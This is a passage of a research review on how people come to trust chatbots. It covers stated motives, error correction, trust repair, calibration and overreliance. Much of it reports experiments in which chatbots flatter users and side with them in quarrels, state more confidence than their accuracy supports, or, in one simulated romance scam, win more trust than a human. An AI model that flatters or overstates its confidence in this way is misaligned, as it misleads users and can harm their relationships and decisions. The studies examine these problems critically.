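A sentence or two about the chatbot's motives changed trust ratings by 1.3 points, although the same program wrote all the replies. The caring description raised every rating in the table. People who heard that the chatbot was manipulative rated it 0.8 points less trustworthy than those who heard that it had no motives, but were only 0.15 points less keen to talk to it again. Suspicion of a chatbot's motives may therefore reduce trust without reducing use by much.

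Some participants may have repeated what the researchers had told them, since the question about trustworthiness followed a warning about deception. The warning concerned honesty as well as care, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Only 44% of those told that the chatbot was manipulative believed it, while 88% believed the caring description and 79% the neutral one. People who concluded for themselves that the chatbot was manipulative rated its trustworthiness at just 2.4. That lower rating is harder to interpret, because a bad conversation could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating.

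People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively too, while conversations with people who thought it manipulative grew more negative. These replies may account for part of the difference in trust, but they differed only because people started with different beliefs about the chatbot.

The 150 people who used ELIZA rated its trustworthiness at about 1.9 regardless of the stated motive, and most agreed strongly that it often talked nonsense. This suggests that the effect of a good motive on trust depends on competence, and is small when a system cannot do its job. Kadambi and colleagues found no such interaction between competence and warmth, but their least competent chatbot was still a modern language model.

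*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) includes an experiment in which an AI system was described either as having a mind or as mindless. The descriptions had little effect, but with only 46 people in the main comparison, the experiment could have detected only large effects.

Warning labels on a flattering chatbot can change what people think of it without changing its effect on them, according to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026).

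Most users are more likely to encounter a commercial motive than a malicious one. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites Farmer and Harding's finding that when the profit motive is explicit, people may pay less for a product if an AI system recommends it than if a human does. This finding concerns spending and does not show whether people would also distrust the system's advice on other subjects.

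People can also be entirely wrong to believe that a chatbot cares about them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated romance scam in which 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners, one of them secretly a language model. They came to trust the model more than the human, although both followed the same script to win their trust.

### Admitting errors and uncertainty

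A chatbot shows a little care when it admits a mistake, since doing so risks making it seem less expert. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had people chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot that asked about their day and told them it liked Italian food. Drew also made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, one group got the correction from Drew itself, another from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a web page.

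People rated Drew 5.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness when it corrected itself, and 4.8 when either of the others made the correction. The gap in perceived expertise was similar. All three corrections were about equally good at changing people's minds about the false claim. Several participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty, and one said that a small mistake made the chatbot feel more real. The researchers recruited 120 people, and the main results cover 102 of them.

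Sen and Lee's experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that self-correction preserves a chatbot's credibility, because it had no group in which Drew made no error and no group in which the error went uncorrected. The lack of an uncorrected group matters more for demonstrated care. A company that knows its chatbot has made a mistake can usually say nothing, and users who never learned about the spinach error might have trusted Drew just as much. If so, admitting the error gained Drew trust only in comparison with having someone else expose it.

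Admitting uncertainty seems to lower trust more. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment with an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of doubt lowered both people's trust and their agreement with its answers. General warnings can also lower trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that, for health questions, messages about the risks of language models reduced every kind of trust it measured but did not change people's confidence in their own decisions about when to rely on the answers.

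*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI system more, but didn't make them better at spotting its errors. A single uncertainty mark for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. A developer who wanted to look candid without losing users' agreement would have some reason to choose the word-by-word marks.

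None of these experiments tests care that involves a sacrifice, such as recommending a rival's product, sending the user to a human, or disappointing users for their own good. An experimenter could, for example, have a chatbot recommend a competitor's free service over its maker's equivalent $20 subscription, and tell only some users that the maker had lost a sale. If those users trusted the chatbot more than the others did, knowing about the lost sale would explain the difference.

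### Errors, dishonesty and repair

Breaking people's trust can also show what it was based on. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a shooting game against a small humanoid robot. The robot promised not to freeze the participant's spaceship and then froze it. With some participants it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and with others it celebrated. Afterwards it either apologised or denied freezing the spaceship.

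Participants could next freeze the robot's ship or take a different bonus worth more points on average (90 against 58). They were more likely to freeze the ship if they had seen the robot celebrate than if they thought it had made a mistake, and more likely if they had heard a denial than an apology. They had lost the same amount from the broken promise either way, so people were willing to give up points to punish apparent bad faith.

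Sebo and colleagues cite research on human job candidates in which denial worked better than apology against an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing. The result with the robot may have differed because players had just watched it freeze them, whereas the people judging the candidates could not be sure the candidates were guilty.

A partner's deliberate choice can damage trust even when it isn't made in bad faith. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, ran a simulated military mission in which a partner led the way and warned of danger. After the pair met a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining an error restored belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a choice restored only belief in its ability. The results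 were similar for human and robot partners.

This distinction could matter for chatbots. A user may forgive a chatbot that gets a dose wrong, but find it harder to forgive one whose maker deliberately left out warnings because they discouraged people from using it. The user would have to know the omission was deliberate, though, and companies rarely volunteer that information.

By contrast, AFRL (2021), a report from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, found that failures of ability damaged trust in teammates much more than failures of benevolence or integrity, and that robot teammates lost more trust than human ones. Kox and colleagues' main result is about how well trust recovers after an explanation, so errors may cause the larger fall in trust and still be easier to repair. Both studies were about trust in teammates on a task, and neither shows how people react when a chatbot they confide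 in turns out to be working against them.

People can also find a machine more engaging yet trust it less, at least when they can see that it is tricking them. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) reports an experiment in which a robot playfully tricked people as it handed something over. People found this robot more enjoyable and engaging than one that handed the object over normally, but less reliable, ethical and benevolent.

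Words repair trust only up to a point. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews experiments with robots in which apologies, explanations and promises worked less well as failures mounted. Breaking a promise to do better reduced trust more than failing again after a simpler attempt at repair. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) cites evidence that compensation may please people more at first, while an apology with an acknowledgment and an explanation does more for trust and willingness to return. Improvement can do more than any of these. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which showing people that the system had improved raised trust above its starting level.

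Friendliness can help a chatbot keep people's trust after it performs poorly. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) asked 132 students in Shanghai to invest virtual coins over seven rounds on the advice of a chatbot. A research assistant secretly wrote the chatbot's replies, which treated some students as friends and addressed others as "master". The researchers fixed the results so that every student lost money in the fourth and sixth rounds. Students with the friendly chatbot entrusted more coins to it, and their investments were steadier after the losses. Its advice had done no better, so performance did not explain the extra trust.

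The same friendliness can count against a chatbot once people suspect its motives. When Dr. Kerry corrected Drew's false health claim, one participant decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" a wish to lie. People may have given the friendly adviser in Shanghai the benefit of the doubt because an investment loss can look like bad luck.

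## Short experiments on flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than they deserve. It changes a chatbot's advice as well as its tone, whereas a friendly chatbot can still tell users that they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal quarrels are the most direct evidence that sycophancy can raise people's trust in a chatbot while making them behave worse toward others. In other experiments, extra flattery did not increase trust, or even reduced it.

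### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models side with people who describe something they have done or plan to do. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral that anyone can download. The researchers calculated the share of replies that affirmed the user's action, counting only replies that clearly took a side.

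| What users wrote | Number of messages | Humans affirmed | Models affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than humans |
| Reddit posts about a conflict in which readers judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Descriptions of harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | No human figure | 47% |

In one of the harmful cases, a user thought of pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it.

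The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points. In that case, models affirmed about 87% of the actions in the general requests. If the 48% for those requests is instead a relative increase, they affirmed about 58%.

The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers Reddit users had voted to be in the wrong. Any judge who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would therefore look more agreeable than humans. But the models sided with the writers 51% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random, and occasional disagreement can't explain a rate that high.

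Newer models still favor the user's view, at least on other kinds of decision. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models, including some of the leading ones of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend since 2024.

In July 2026 *Science* published a letter about the audit, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that online comments may be a poor guide to how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and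 an assistant. They defended using strangers' judgments, saying that many users see AI as a neutral outsider and that their results were similar with paid online raters.

Meng's objection is reasonable, since a close friend might also have taken the user's side. It weakens the claim that chatbots flatter users more than other people do, but it matters less for the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply with each other.

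### Higher trust and less willingness to make amends

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults and registered their analysis plans in advance. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from Reddit. Reddit readers had judged the person in each dilemma to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with that person. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their imagined actions, then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma and answered questions.

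In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Hidden instructions made the chatbot either take their side or decline to. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table shows how answers differed between people who got the flattering reply and people who got the disapproving one, in points on 7-point scales:

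| | Imagined dilemmas, first experiment | Imagined dilemmas, second experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's performance | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

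In the live chat, flattered users felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the first experiment and the live chat, flattery raised performance trust by 6 to 8%, moral trust by 6 to 9%, and willingness to return by 13%.

Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, so the difference between the replies caused both the extra trust and the reluctance to make amends. They also measured trust and an outcome related to welfare in the same people after the same exchange, which few studies of trust do.

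The effect appeared in participants' messages to the other person as well as in their ratings. About 75% of those who read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of the reason.

Anat Perry, a social psychologist whose commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026) appeared in the same issue of *Science*, suggested to Scientific American that people like such replies because subtle flattery makes them feel good (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*). Many participants did not see the replies as flattery, however, and often described the chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

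The second experiment tested whether it matters who people think is advising them. Participants were told that the reply came from either a person or an AI system, although AI had written all the replies. Those who thought it came from AI rated it 0.56 points lower on performance trust and 1.09 points lower on moral trust. But the flattering reply changed their view of the dilemma as much as it did for those who thought it came from a person, so people can trust a source less without being less influenced by it.

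Flattery made people more sure they were right and less willing to make amends, and both effects were stronger in those who thought the adviser was objective. Cheng and colleagues measured this impression but did not vary it, so people may have called the advice objective because they already liked it.

### What the experiments leave open

The main weakness is that both replies took a side. If people trusted the chatbot that said "you were right" more than the one that said "you were wrong", flattery may have raised their trust, criticism may have lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann add that the design does not show how people would have behaved without consulting AI. The flattered participants might have been just as stubborn if they had told no one about the quarrel.

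A later study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), suggests that a large part of the gap comes from people disliking candour. In the study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions. The others had hidden instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic.

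People trusted the accuracy-first version about half a point less than the ordinary one on a 5-point scale, and found it less respectful and less satisfying. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the ordinary one, which already endorsed users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time in separate tests. If current chatbots already flatter people about as much as people like, a company would lose approval by making its chatbot more candid but gain little by making it more flattering.

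With about 50 people per version, though, the study could have missed a small benefit from extra flattery. Naveed and Fain also could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the chatbot expressed it. People exchanged about the same number of messages with all four versions, so lower trust did not noticeably shorten the conversations.

Intentions are also a weak measure of welfare, since someone who says they won't apologise may still apologise later. The case for harm is clearer in the imagined dilemmas, where outside readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, than in the live chat, where nobody heard the other side.

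The participants were also all Americans who took part in English. Norms about apology and disagreement differ between cultures, so the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere. Each person had only one exchange, so the experiments cannot show whether people would still trust the chatbot if a friend later cut off contact with them.

### When people notice flattery

An earlier study found the opposite effect on trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. They gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot, and then gave a final answer. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they had said. After the first question, they could choose whether to keep using the chatbot.

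Of the people with ordinary ChatGPT, 94% consulted it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 58% of those with the flattering version. On a questionnaire, trust rose among users of ordinary ChatGPT and fell among users of the flattering version, although by less than one point on a 5-point scale.

The 58% figure probably overstates how many people trusted the flattering chatbot, because when it repeated someone's own guess, that person counted as following it merely by keeping the guess. Carro also excluded 70 people, or 41% of participants, some because they had not followed the instructions and others because the chatbot had answered accurately instead of agreeing. The second reason applied only to the group using the flattering chatbot, so the people left in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Carro acknowledges that the flattery was extreme, and many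 participants recognised that something was wrong with the chatbot.

Subtler agreement may escape suspicion. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people spend about six minutes discussing driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either moved toward the user's opinion or kept giving both sides, and it either praised the user or used a neutral tone. People rated how authentic it seemed from 1 to 7:

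| | Agreed with the user | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People found the chatbot least authentic when it both praised them and agreed with them. Twenty-six people who got both were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". But when the chatbot agreed in a neutral tone, some people took this as a sign that they were right, and one said it agreed because "I was making good points".

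Sun and Wang conclude that effusive agreement lowers trust and neutral agreement raises it, but their evidence is indirect. They found that the combination of tone and agreement affected perceived authenticity, which was associated with trust. The effect on authenticity was small (p = 0.033), and people rated the praising versions as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones.

The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which also varied whether replies were warm and human-like, gives this idea some support. Flattery raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the reply was neutral in style, but it seems to have barely raised trust when the reply was warm, though the estimate is imprecise. Warmth did not significantly change how flattery affected people's willingness to make amends. Flattery that looks insincere may therefore win less trust without becoming less harmful.

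People can easily recognise flattery when someone asks them to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher in sycophancy than others. Otherwise, people may think a chatbot that agrees with them is fair. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased, and they chose to talk to the flattering ones more often.

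Telling users about the flattery reduces trust a little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. A banner identifying the chatbot only as AI made no detectable difference. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations, performance trust by 0.11 and willingness to return by 0.15.

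The warning did not make people feel less understood or cared for, and it did not detectably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. It could still have had a small benefit, raising willingness to make amends by up to 0.17 standard deviations. But people who saw the warning did not discount the chatbot's advice as much as they should have.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra flattery can make a chatbot less useful and slightly less popular. Their 1,510 participants made choices such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They talked to either an ordinary chatbot or an extra-flattering one before some choices, and to neither before others. The ordinary chatbot supported the user's initial leaning in 62% of its arguments, but talking to it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared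 with no chat. It also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer.

The extra-flattering chatbot did not bring people significantly closer together or push them further apart. Users rated it slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.10). These tiny differences suggest that demand for flattery has a limit.

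This is compatible with the results on quarrels. Few people judge themselves by an investment of a few dollars, but a fight with a sister can make someone wonder whether they are a good person. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared a moderately flattering chatbot with a very flattering one and did not test a disapproving one.

### Whether being able to check makes the difference

The results may conflict because people punish flattery when they can find out that it was wrong. They can look up when Napoleon died, but not who was right in a quarrel. Jones and colleagues found that people relied more on an accurate assistant only if they learned the right answers, which also supports this explanation.

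Carro revealed the correct answers to half the people in each group. Among users of the flattering chatbot, self-reported trust fell significantly for those who saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not for those who didn't (p = 0.26). Carro nevertheless concludes that people distrusted the flattering chatbot whether or not they could check its answers. Sixteen people who never saw the correct answers followed the chatbot on every question, but 15 of them said it was unreliable, and 12 of the 16 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

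This test is inconclusive. With only about 25 people in each half, it could easily have missed a real fall in trust among those who did not see the answers. Carro also did not report a direct test of whether trust fell more in one half than in the other. The 16 people's comments suggest that some people can detect flattery without knowing the truth. These people may have known they were guessing, so a chatbot that accepted every guess looked suspicious. Someone who describes a quarrel usually thinks they have a good case, so they have less reason to be suspicious when the chatbot agrees.

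A correct answer also protects people only if they learn it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot made people more confident but less likely to find the rule.

The studies differ in too many ways to show that checking is the cause. Carro's chatbot flattered people more obviously than the one in the live chats, and its users had less at stake personally. An experiment on real quarrels could separate these explanations. Researchers could recruit pairs of friends who had fallen out, have one friend in each pair talk to a chatbot that flattered either blatantly or subtly, and later show half of these chatbot users the other friend's account. If trust in the subtle chatbot fell only among people who read that account, the ability to check would matter. If trust in the blatant chatbot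 fell even among people who never read it, flattery that people could recognise without checking would also reduce trust.

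## Experiments on whether trust matches accuracy

If trust follows capability, people should trust an AI system more when its answers are more often right. The experiments on competence described so far mostly changed how capable a chatbot seemed. Other researchers compare people's confidence in a system with its actual accuracy to see whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's reliability. Lee and See set calibrated trust as the goal for automation. In experiments with language models, people's confidence has depended heavily on how long and how assertive an answer is.

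### Calibration and discrimination

A person's confidence in a system is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Suppose someone gives each of 100 answers a 70% chance of being right. If 70 of them are right, that person is perfectly calibrated.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

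Expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of answers × |average confidence − accuracy|)

For example, a user might be 90% confident in 60 of a chatbot's answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 60% confident in another 40, of which 20 (50%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. This measure does not show whether someone is too confident or not confident enough.

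Someone who gives 70% confidence to each of 100 answers, 70 of which are right, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which 30 are wrong. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. To measure it, researchers calculate how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. This figure, the AUC, is 0.5 for someone who is guessing which answers are right and 1 for someone who always tells them apart.

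### What people think language models know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, applied both measures to 301 Americans. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also used each model's output to calculate its internal confidence, a probability that users do not normally see.

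| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Small GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
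| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the differences between people and models the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. With ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

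The evidence for poor discrimination is stronger than the evidence for overestimation. The researchers chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so hard questions were more common than usual. The small GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Someone who correctly expected its usual performance would therefore have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, whose users had the largest calibration error, because the model was about equally accurate on the chosen questions (50%) and the full set (51%).

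In a second set of experiments, the explanations varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling whether the answers were right. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. People were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure".

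The researchers simulated honest wording by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, but nobody used a chatbot that worked this way. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best results on the same data, so a real chatbot would probably do less well. For GPT-3.5, the average calibration error across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.203, still better than the 0.264 for ordinary explanations.

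Better-calibrated confidence did not lead to better decisions. When people answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People can doubt an answer without knowing a better one. Doubt may help more in everyday life, where they can look something up or ask someone who knows.

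### Newer evidence on people and models

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, also found that participants were poor at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Each of its 5,151 American participants saw a screenshot of only one answer and did not estimate a probability, so it is not a replication. The answer concerned how to care for a snake plant, a simple physics problem, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong version of the medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

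People rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. Some screenshots also showed whether the chatbot had high or low confidence, which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was right. People rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The confidence marking therefore changed ratings about as much as correctness did, even though it carried no information.

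The same people reacted strongly when the researchers told them whether an answer was correct. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by about 0.5 points if the answer was correct and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong. People seem to want to trust accurate systems but often can't recognise them.

Matching a chatbot's wording to its confidence helps only if that confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues used internal probabilities, but a user who asks a chatbot how sure it is gets only its stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. However, two models beat a human tester.

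One reason may be that a model's stated confidence partly reflects whether it has settled on an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found this pattern in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset. Confident wording can also be a poor guide to accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whether their wording was strong or weak.

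### Learning from a system's record

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned which systems to trust only if they found out the right answers. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four. On the fifth, which the student was unsure about, it always argued against the student's answer. Students found out the right answer after each discussion in the first experiment but not in the second.

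| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Adopted its fifth answer, having learned the right answers | Adopted its fifth answer, not having learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to either learn the right answers or not, and found the same pattern. People relied heavily on the assistants from the start and did so less only when they saw evidence of errors, so they relied on the good assistants without first seeing proof that they were good.

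The students' stated opinions matched the assistant's accuracy slightly better than their behaviour did. Even without learning the answers, students with the always-wrong assistant rated it as making more errors (4.0 on a 7-point scale) than students with the always-right one did (3.0), but they did not rely on it less on the fifth question.

The result also bears on perceived care, because students who learned that their assistant had always been wrong could not tell whether the cause was incompetence or bad intent. They thought it about equally likely that the assistant was making mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9).

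These conditions were unusually hard because Jones and colleagues picked questions that students tended to get wrong and told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Ordinary users also come across errors on their own. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed people in German-speaking countries about "hallucinations", plausible but false statements by chatbots. About half of the 187 users said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, and 31% reported a significant loss. Some already matched their trust to the stakes, including one who trusted the answers completely "if it's ok to be wrong".

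### Measuring appropriate reliance

Calibration concerns what people believe about a system, but harm usually comes from what they do with its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately (r = 0.43) with how often they followed its advice, explaining about 18% of the variation.

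Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures of behaviour. Both require people to answer before and after seeing the advice:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the right answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep their right answer when the AI was wrong.

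Suppose that a person first answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the AI answers 80 correctly, with 48 that both get right. The AI can then correct the person on 32 questions and mislead them on 12. Both are wrong on the other 8. If the person keeps their answer whenever the two agree, and never finds the right answer to those 8, the results are as follows:

| What the person does | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final right answers |
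|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Follows it in half of disagreements, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 |
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 28 of 32 good corrections and resists 9 of 12 bad ones | 0.875 | 0.75 | 85 |
| Judges every disagreement correctly | 1 | 1 | 92 |

The selective person answers five more questions correctly than the AI, because they reject nine bad corrections and only four good ones. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad does best here by always following the AI, because it is right more often than they are. Relying heavily on an AI can therefore be sensible even when people are poor at judging its advice.

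The two measures leave out questions on which the person and the AI initially agree because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, agreement does not show reliance. But agreement can do harm, for example when a flattering chatbot confirms a mistake the user would otherwise have checked.

An older method counts every case in which someone ends up with the AI's wrong answer as overreliance. If the selective person and the AI chose the same wrong answer on the 8 questions they both got wrong, the overreliance rate by this method is 11 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, or 55%. Schemmer and colleagues' method counts only the other 12 questions, and the person gave in to bad advice on 3 of them, or 25%.

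Studies that use different methods are therefore hard to compare. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older approach, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two assessed whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. Twenty recruited people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Few tracked how reliance developed over time.

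A 2025 review by Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, points to a further difficulty with chatbots. A chatbot's answer can be partly right or a matter of opinion, and many questions about relationships, careers or ethics have no agreed answer to score people against. If a man asks whether to apologise to a friend, neither of Schemmer and colleagues' measures can be calculated until someone decides what he ought to do.

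### Automation bias and attempts to reduce it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of one's own judgment or other evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues list it among the causes of overreliance, along with assertive wording, lack of time and limited attention. They give the example of lawyers who filed a brief citing six court cases that a language model had made up.

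In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to choose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. For those meals, people without AI help chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people who saw the wrong suggestion with a simple explanation did so only 8% of the time. The wrong suggestions apparently led many people to miss answers they could have found alone.

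Other participants had to think first. Some chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited for it to appear, and some had to ask for it. When the AI was wrong, they followed its choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who got suggestions with simple explanations. They also found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. They still did worse than people with no AI, and across all the meals these steps did not significantly change performance.

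Users also rated these designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). Trust and the wish to use the system often were slightly lower, but not significantly so. Across participants, those who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, though this is only a correlation. A company that chose its design by user ratings would have little reason to pick the one that made people think. Naveed and Fain found a clearer drop in satisfaction when they told a chatbot to put accuracy before agreement.

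Thinking first may also help some people more than others. Among those who enjoy demanding thought, it raised the share of completely correct decisions from 2% to 11% when the AI's suggestion was bad. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

Explanations let users check an AI system's reasoning, but in two studies they did little to help people rely on it appropriately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one. Appropriate reliance rose by 2 to 4 percentage points overall, but the study found no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that analyses written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

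*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people shown explanations with examples were better at accepting the AI's good corrections than people shown only a list of the case's features. But they were worse at resisting bad corrections than people shown no explanation. This moves people closer to always following the AI, which helps only if the AI is right much more often than they are.

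Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of answers reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Users may also misread signals of confidence. One person they interviewed took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

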